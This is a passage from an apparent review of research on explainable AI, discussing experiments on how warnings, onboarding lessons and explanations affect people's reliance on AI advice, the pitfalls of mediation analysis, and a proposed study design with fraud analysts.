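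The review task shows that people can find it hard to use what they know about an AI's errors. There are only two answers, so when an AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A user who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and chose the opposite answer whenever a warning appeared would have got 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of 30 right, or 87%. Participants with the warnings did worse than the AI's 73%, and the warnings did not significantly improve their accuracy on either weak group. Cabrera and colleagues think people knew that the AI was probably wrong but not whether to overrule it. Warnings that recommended the opposite answer might have worked better.

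The paper also reports that people relied on the AI more for ordinary items when they had warnings about the items it handled poorly, which makes sense because a warning on some items implies that the others are safer. On the ordinary items, it reports significant gains over people working alone, but not over people who had the AI's answers without warnings. The descriptions also had no significant effect on how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again.

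Because the warnings stayed on the screen, participants could use them without remembering anything. But accuracy rose over the 30 items among people who had warnings about reviews and birds, which suggests that they learned something. A further set of items without warnings would have shown whether their mental models had changed.

### Lessons before the task

Mozannar and colleagues used onboarding, which means teaching people about an AI's weaknesses before they start working with it. In the first task, people decided whether a blurred road photo contained a traffic light. The researchers recorded 25 people's decisions with and without the AI, and an algorithm then searched for kinds of photo where people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model described each kind in words.

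In each lesson, the participant judged an example and learned whether she and the AI had been right. She then read a description of that kind of photo, along with how well people and the AI did on such photos and whether to rely on the AI for them. At the end, she repeated any lessons she had got wrong. A comparison group practised on examples chosen by an algorithm from earlier research, with the same feedback but no descriptions or advice.

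The second task was to answer multiple-choice exam questions on a range of subjects with help from GPT-3.5, which gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation. In some conditions, a recommendation to use or ignore the AI also appeared on screen during the task. About 50 people took part in each arm of the traffic-light experiment.

| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
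| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| ... after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| ... after practice with feedback only | 80.4% | not tested |
| ... with recommendations on screen | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| ... after lessons, with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, and the gain remained significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.042). Following the AI more often can't explain this gain, because people and the AI were about equally accurate.

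The gain could still come from people getting better at the task itself. The lessons included feedback on blurred photos, so people may have learned both when to trust the AI and how to recognise a distant traffic light. Mozannar and colleagues argue that familiarity doesn't explain the gain because practice with feedback alone did not produce a significant one. But practice did raise accuracy by 3.2 points, more than half as much as the lessons, and the 2.2-point difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The researchers could have settled this by testing people without the AI after the lessons, since improvement there would show that they had got better at recognising traffic lights.

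The lessons made no detectable difference on the exam questions. The standard errors imply a 95% interval of about −5 to +4 points, so a small benefit remains possible. On-screen recommendations may have reduced accuracy, which was five points lower than with the AI's answers alone, but this difference was not significant after correction (p = 0.10).

The researchers give two reasons for the null result. First, GPT-3.5 often expressed uncertainty in its explanations, which already warned people about some errors. Second, people knew much less than the AI, and someone who is right on 53% of questions gains from overruling the AI only on subjects where its accuracy is below 53%. In both tasks, even people who got no lessons had seen a card with basic information about the AI's accuracy, so the lessons had to improve on that.

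The lessons may have worked on one task and not the other because they improved people's own skill without improving their mental models of the AI. A few minutes of feedback can teach someone what a blurred traffic light looks like, but not the contents of a dozen exam subjects, and the gain appeared only on the traffic-light task. However, the gap in knowledge between people and GPT-3.5 would produce the same pattern.

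## Separating the effect of the explanation from the effect of understanding

Randomly assigning explanations or lessons doesn't show how much of an explanation's benefit comes from what it teaches people about the AI. Researchers often try to estimate this with mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and a part that doesn't.

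### Mediation analysis

Here the mediator is the user's mental model. Let E be 1 for people who get an explanation and 0 for people who get only the AI's advice. Let M be a person's score on a test of her mental model, and P her performance:

```
M = α0 + α1·E + u
P = β0 + β1·E + β2·M + v
```

The terms u and v stand for everything else that affects each score, and researchers estimate the α and β terms by regression. α1 is how much the explanation raises the mental-model score. β2 is the difference in performance between people in the same condition whose mental-model scores differ by one point. β1 is the difference in performance between people with and without an explanation who have the same mental-model score. The effects are then:

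```
direct effect   = β1
indirect effect = α1·β2
total effect    = β1 + α1·β2
```

Suppose explanations raise fraud analysts' scores on a prediction task by 10 points, and each point is associated with 0.3 points of decision accuracy. The indirect effect is 3 points. If analysts with explanations are 4 points more accurate overall, the direct effect is the remaining 1 point.

*A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis* (Imai, Keele and Tingley, 2010) sets out when such numbers can be interpreted as causal effects. It defines the indirect effect as the change in performance that would result if an analyst's mental model changed as much as the explanation would change it, while everything else, including whether she sees the explanation, stayed the same. Nobody can observe this, because no analyst can read an explanation and keep the mental model she would have had without it.

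Researchers have to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of understanding by comparing different people, which requires two assumptions. The first is that nothing influences both who gets the explanation and how people score, which random assignment ensures. The second is that, among people in the same condition with the same measured background, no unmeasured factor affects both their mental models and their performance. Randomly assigning the explanation doesn't guarantee this, because people's mental models still depend on their individual characteristics, and data from the experiment can't test it.

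### How a hidden cause misleads the analysis

Suppose the analysts differ in ability, A, which nobody has measured. The explanation improves their mental models, but only ability affects their performance:

```
M = 0.5·E + A
P = 0.5·A
```

The true direct and indirect effects are both zero, since neither the explanation nor the mental model does anything to performance. The researchers can't include A in their regression, so they use E and M. The first line implies that A = M − 0.5·E, and putting this into the second gives:

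```
P = 0.5·(M − 0.5·E) = 0.5·M − 0.25·E

indirect effect = 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25
direct effect   = −0.25
```

The researchers would correctly find that the total effect of the explanation is zero, but they would wrongly conclude both that it helps people by teaching them about the AI and that it harms them in some other way.

For example, two analysts can have the same mental-model score of 1 but different abilities. The analyst without an explanation must have an ability of 1, so her performance is 0.5. The analyst with an explanation needs an ability of only 0.5 to get the same score, so her performance is 0.25. This gap appears in the regression as harm from the explanation.

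A larger sample wouldn't remove the false effects, and a less precise test of mental models would only shrink them. If luck accounted for half of the variation in scores within each group, the analysis would give +0.125 and −0.125. Measuring ability beforehand and adding it to both equations would remove the false effects in this example, but real analysts also differ in motivation, attention and much else.

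Imai and colleagues therefore recommend a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strongly u and v would have to correlate for the indirect effect to vanish. They applied it to an experiment with 1,801 unemployed people, some of whom attended workshops on looking for work. The workshops seemed to reduce depression slightly by making people more confident about their search. For those who attended, a correlation of −0.165 would bring this indirect effect to zero, and −0.06 would make it statistically uncertain. In another study, the indirect effect would vanish at a correlation of 0.48. In the analyst example, u and v correlate perfectly.

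A hidden cause can also be something the explanation itself changes. A heat map might teach factory workers about the AI and also make them look harder at the circuit board. If workers who look harder also learn more about the AI, researchers who measure understanding but not attention will attribute some of the benefit of attention to understanding. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, considers such overlap very likely and argues that researchers should generally expect mediation analyses to be invalid.

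### Mediation in a study of explanations

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts and images from SHAP, LIME and similar methods, once alone and once with a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. Each time, people rated their understanding of how the model worked and their trust in its prediction on a five-point scale. The written explanations raised understanding ratings by 0.35 points and trust ratings by 0.26. According to a mediation analysis, 0.24 points of the gain in trust came through understanding, and the direct effect of the explanations was only 0.02.

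Because each person rated the charts both with and without the text, stable differences between people, such as ability or a habit of giving high ratings, can't explain this result. But a temporary impression could, because someone who finds a text impressive may rate both her understanding and her trust more highly. Suppose such impressions moved both ratings equally and accounted for 68% of the variation in how much people's ratings of understanding changed. The analysis would then give almost exactly the same 0.24 and 0.02, even if understanding had no effect on trust.

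The texts also contained direct reasons to trust the AI. The one about circuit boards included the finding that heat maps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Truss and colleagues accept that they measured understanding without separately changing it, so the analysis can't establish the cause. They found the same pattern in an earlier sample of 63 people who read explanations by GPT-4o, but that study had the same design and would have the same bias. Neither study measured decisions or tested whether people's understanding was correct, so the results provide little evidence about joint performance.

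### Crossing explanations with training

A better approach is to change people's mental models independently of the explanation. In a crossed design, researchers randomly assign each person to get an explanation or not, and separately to get training about the AI or not. The accuracies in this table are invented:

| | No explanation | Explanation | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 70% | 74% | +4 |
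| Training | 78% | 79% | +1 |
| Effect of training | +8 | +5 | |

The explanation adds four points for untrained analysts and one for trained analysts. The interaction is the difference, −3 points. Because the explanation and the training were assigned at random, the gains can be attributed to them.

In the table, people who had already learned about the AI gained less from the explanation. This would happen if the explanation works by teaching people about it, but it could also have other causes. If nobody could score above 80% on these transactions, trained analysts had only two points left to gain. They might also have skipped the explanations because they felt they knew enough.

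The training might change more than mental models. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes research in which knowledge about AI made people more sceptical of it, and a study in which such knowledge influenced trust through people's attitudes. This suggests another reading of the eight-point gain: the training may have made analysts warier in general but no better informed about this model.

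An interaction of zero wouldn't rule out an indirect effect either. Suppose analysts learned from the explanation that the model makes mistakes about first-time customers, and from the training that it makes mistakes about large refunds. The two gains could add up, giving accuracies of 70%, 74%, 78% and 82%, even though all of the improvement came from better mental models.

The table would be more informative if a prediction task showed that trained analysts knew as much about the model without explanations as with them. The one-point gain would then be the effect of the explanation with the mental model held fixed, which Chetty and Imai (2025) call a controlled direct effect in *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms*. The other three points would be the indirect effect only if the direct effect were also one point for untrained analysts.

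Even randomly assigning both the explanation and the mediator is not enough to identify an indirect effect, as Keele, Tingley and colleagues point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search Intervention*. Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) also warn in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* that experiments can't overcome certain threats to conclusions about mediators. One difficulty is that people differ. Suppose half the analysts are novices, who learn from explanations but can't use what they learn, and the other half are veterans, who could use the knowledge but ignore explanations.

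| | Rise in mental-model score from the explanation | Accuracy gained per point of score | True indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20 points | 0 | 0 |
| Veterans | 0 points | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average | 10 points | 0.2 | 0 |

Multiplying the two averages gives an indirect effect of two points, even though the explanation doesn't help any analyst in this way. Researchers can reduce this risk by estimating the effects separately for groups likely to differ, such as novices and veterans.

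In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023) had 410 people judge from photographs whether mushrooms were edible or poisonous. In a crossed design, some people got explanations of the AI's predictions (feature attributions and examples), and some got extra information about how the AI worked. People with explanations performed better, but the researchers found no effect of the extra information.

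This shows that explanations can help without separate training, but it isn't strong evidence against the value of understanding. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on explanations and decisions, reports that the researchers suspected they had given people too little information. The information was also about how the AI worked, and people may learn about a mechanism without learning anything that improves the result, as in the music study by Kulesza and colleagues.

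Crossed designs also need many participants. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of eight points and each of the four groups has 100 people, an estimated interaction of −3 points would have a 95% interval of roughly −6.1 to +0.1. Detecting a three-point interaction 80% of the time would take about 220 people per group.

### Separating the AI's right and wrong answers

Two very different effects could produce the invented accuracies. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time. The table shows two sets of follow rates that give the same results:

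| | Accuracy | Account 1: right answers followed | Account 1: wrong answers followed | Account 2: right answers followed | Account 2: wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70% | 80% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Explanation only | 74% | 80% | 50% | 86% | 74% |
| Training only | 78% | 80% | 30% | 83% | 42% |
| Both | 79% | 80% | 25% | 88% | 57% |

In account 1, explanations and training both help analysts catch errors. Explanations help less after training, as we would expect if both taught analysts to recognize the same weaknesses in the AI.

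In account 2, the explanation makes analysts follow the AI more whether it is right or wrong. Training helps them catch errors, but adding the explanation raises the share of wrong answers they follow from 42% to 57%. This lowers their accuracy by three points, while following more right answers raises it by four, for a net gain of one point. The interaction is the same as in account 1, but here it appears because the explanation undoes part of the training. Only the separate follow rates for right and wrong answers distinguish the two accounts.

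Reporting results separately can also reveal effects that differ between people. In another experiment, Cau and Spano (2025) found that explanations of individual outputs raised accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, the explanations reduced overreliance among people who don't especially enjoy effortful thinking, but increased it among those who do. An average over all participants could hide both effects.

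### Taking the explanation away

If an explanation has taught people something, they should still benefit when they no longer see it. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) tested this with 1,200 online workers in six groups of 200. The workers had to tell three similar species of wild bee apart in 30 photographs, judging the first ten alone, the next ten with an AI's help and the last ten alone.

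During the middle phase, one group saw only the AI's answer and another also saw its confidence. The other four groups saw both, plus one of four kinds of explanation. Two kinds used green and red to mark which visual features had mattered, and the other two showed similar photographs from the training data.

People were more accurate with the AI's help, but explanations made no noticeable difference to the improvement. In the last phase, all six groups did about as well as they had in the first. Chiaburu and colleagues concluded that the explanations had no observable lasting effect on learning.

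This result is about learning to recognise bees. The last phase removed the AI as well as the explanations, so people had no opportunity to use anything they had learned about the AI. Someone who had noticed that it often confused two of the species would have scored no better. What researchers leave on the screen determines what kind of learning they can detect:

| What people see in the final test | What could make people who had explanations do better |
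|---|---|
| Only the case | They learned the task |
| The case and the AI's answer | They learned the task or when to trust the AI |
| The case, the AI's answer and an explanation | Either kind of learning, or help from the explanation on the screen |

To test whether explanations improve mental models, researchers should remove the explanations but keep the AI's answers. A further test without the AI would show whether people had learned the task. The pension experiment described earlier removed the explanations and the AI's answers at the same time.

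The bee experiment was also a weak test of learning the task. People had only ten explained photographs to learn from, and Chiaburu and colleagues note that tiredness may have affected the last phase. They also planned to exclude anyone who got fewer than three photographs right in any phase, which would remove people who guessed badly at first and then learned a lot. Someone guessing among the three species has about a 30% chance of falling below that cut-off in any one phase.

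The most useful result may be how often people agreed with the AI when it was wrong. People who saw only its answer agreed with 47% of the wrong ones, and those who also saw its confidence agreed with 52%. With marked features the figures were 48% and 45%, and with similar photographs they were 63% and 69%. Only the similar photographs made people copy wrong answers more often, although the paper concludes this about explanations in general. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) similarly reports that explanations with examples seemed to make predictions easier to interpret but were associated with more reliance on wrong advice.

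*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) describes a related design by Celar and Byrne. People saw an AI's predictions with explanations for 16 cases, then made predictions for 16 new cases from the facts alone. This tests what people remember without an explanation in front of them. Like other prediction tasks, it should include plenty of cases that the AI gets wrong.

### Control explanations and unaided skill

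An explanation also gives people something to read. They may spend longer on the case, take it more seriously or trust the AI more because its answer seems to come with reasons. Researchers can separate these effects from the effect of the content by adding a control explanation that is as empty as the ones in the nutrition app but has the same length and style as the real one. Comparing people who get the control with people who get no explanation shows the effect of having an explanation at all.

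Truss and colleagues compared charts alone with charts accompanied by a text of roughly 200 words. A third condition with an irrelevant text of the same length could have shown whether the content of the explanations had increased trust.

A good control explanation is hard to write. If people notice that the text is empty, they may take it as evidence that the AI is bad, so researchers should ask a separate group to rate both kinds of explanation in advance. The control also must not reveal anything about the AI's errors.

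Even an informative explanation might help by teaching people the task. A new analyst who reads an explanation that mentions a mismatched address learns something about fraud as well as about the model. Another control could therefore give people equally long tips on recognising fraud that don't mention the model. If the tips help as much as the explanations, there is no reason to attribute the explanations' benefit to a better mental model of the AI.

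A more direct check is to measure people's unaided accuracy before and after they learn about the AI. If training raises joint accuracy by eight points while unaided accuracy stays the same, the gain probably didn't come from the analysts getting better at recognising fraud. The traffic-light experiment by Mozannar and colleagues did not include this check.

If unaided accuracy rises too, the researchers can't just subtract that rise from the rise in joint accuracy, because an analyst's skill affects the joint result only when she acts on her own view. They also can't safely add her final skill to the mediation equations, because it might be an effect of the explanation. Imai and colleagues stress that the background variables in such an analysis must predate the treatment, so the equations can include her skill measured at the start.

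### When to test understanding

A prediction task, like an explanation task, can itself teach people about the AI. If people do it before making their decisions, it may improve those decisions, perhaps more for people who see explanations, because they have more to think about. That would distort the comparison between people with and without explanations.

Testing people before and after an explanation has a similar problem. *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad et al., 2023) asked people which facts about a patient had influenced an AI's prediction of heart disease, then showed them an explanation and asked again. After the first test, people know what to look for in the explanation, so they may learn more from it than ordinary users would. A comparison group tested only after seeing the explanation would show how much this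 matters.

If the prediction task comes after the decisions, it can't influence them. But people may learn about the AI while making the decisions, and those who decide carefully may learn more. The score would then be partly a result of how people approached the decisions, which makes it a poor mediator.

One solution is to randomly assign half the participants to do the prediction task before making decisions and half to do it afterward. If both halves decide equally well, the prediction task probably had little effect on the decisions. Researchers who only want to know whether an explanation improves mental models on average can give the prediction task to a separate random group that makes no decisions.

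Researchers also have to choose what kind of understanding to measure. In *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024), people who made more use of an AI's explanations scored higher on a test of concepts about how the AI worked. But one explanation, which listed the AI's top five moves, was associated with higher concept scores and worse predictions of the AI's next move. The researchers suspected that people had followed this explanation too closely. For that explanation, α1 would be positive if the mediator were concept scores but negative if it were prediction accuracy, and the sign of the indirect effect could change as a result.

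### A study plan

A seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany in spring 2025 tried to produce experiment designs that researchers could reuse. Its report, *Explainability in Focus* by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, separates self-reported understanding from observed understanding and recommends measuring both, so that researchers can see whether people's confidence matches what they know. It also recommends looking at answers to individual questions, since a total score can hide what people misunderstand.

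In one of the report's plans, nurses choose which patient gets a free bed in intensive care. Each nurse first chooses without help and then sees an AI's ranking of the patients. One group sees only the ranking, another also sees which facts counted most, and a third sees what would have changed the ranking. The AI is right in 80% of cases, and the researchers report performance separately for its right and wrong recommendations. They can add a prediction task after the decisions.

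This plan would give a good estimate of the total effect of each explanation. The nurses' first choices also show whether they are getting better at the task itself. But the plan can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of understanding, because it varies only the explanations. Stumpf and colleagues describe the prediction task as optional and "not as crucial for this task". In that task, nurses who had explanations still see them, while the baseline group doesn't, so the scores partly measure how much the explanations reveal the answers.

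A study that tests both hypotheses could build on this plan. With the fraud analysts, it might go as follows:

1. Measure how accurate the model is on different kinds of transaction, and pick a weakness that analysts can recognise and correct. Publish the hypotheses, the analysis and the rules for excluding people in advance.
2. Collect a large pool of transactions and give each analyst a random selection, with the model right on 80% of them. The results will then not depend on four or five unusual errors.
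3. Ask everyone to judge 20 transactions without the AI and without feedback, to measure their initial skill.
4. Randomly assign the analysts to six groups. They get no explanations, control explanations or informative explanations, combined with either a lesson on where the model fails or an equally long lesson on something irrelevant.
5. Before giving any feedback, show the model's answers for five transactions, with the assigned explanations, and ask everyone how well they feel they understand the model.
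6. Let them practise on 30 transactions with the model's advice and the assigned explanations, and show the right answer after each. The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues suggests, though it doesn't prove, that explanations need such feedback.
7. Test them without feedback on 40 new transactions with the assigned explanations and on 40 with the model's advice alone, in random order.
8. Give a random half of each group a prediction task before step 7 and the other half the same task after it. Hide all explanations, use equal numbers of the model's right and wrong answers, and also ask when the model is likely to fail.
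9. Finish with 20 more transactions without the AI, to see whether the analysts have become better at recognising fraud.

The researchers should compare participants by assigned group, including those who ignored the explanations or learned nothing from the lesson. They should first report how often participants followed the AI's right answers and how often they followed its wrong ones. If they then use mediation analysis, they should include a sensitivity analysis.

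With 220 people per group, the study would need 1,320 analysts. That sample could detect a moderate effect of the lesson but not an effect of explanations as small as the average in Haag's meta-analysis, so it makes sense for a first study to use explanations that seemed unusually helpful in a pilot.

The possible results would bear on the two hypotheses as follows:

| Result | What it would mean |
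|---|---|
| Informative explanations satisfy analysts and help them tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, so accuracy rises above that with advice alone | Supports the first hypothesis, that satisfying explanations improve performance |
| Control explanations raise satisfaction but not accuracy | Counts against the idea that satisfaction itself improves performance |
| The lesson improves predictions of the model's errors and joint accuracy, but not unaided skill | Supports the second hypothesis, that performance depends on the mental model |
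| The lesson improves those predictions but not joint accuracy | Counts against the second hypothesis for this task |
| Analysts who practised with informative explanations predict errors better and stay more accurate after the explanations disappear, with no gain in unaided skill | Suggests that explanations help partly through understanding |
| The gain from explanations disappears along with them | Suggests that the effect is mainly direct |

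The first result would be stronger evidence if informative explanations also beat control explanations, since that would show their content mattered. The third would be stronger evidence if the gain came mostly from transactions affected by the weakness the lesson described, such as those by first-time customers, because a general rise in caution would more likely appear across all kinds of transaction.

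The last result needs a further check, because analysts who get used to explanations may do badly when they disappear, even if they have learned something about the model. If their accuracy falls below that of analysts who never had explanations, they have probably come to depend on the explanations, and the test would underestimate what they learned. Rohrer et al. (2022) warn that a single study can rarely satisfactorily explain how an effect comes about. Repeating the experiment with a longer period without explanations would show whether analysts recover and start to use what they know.
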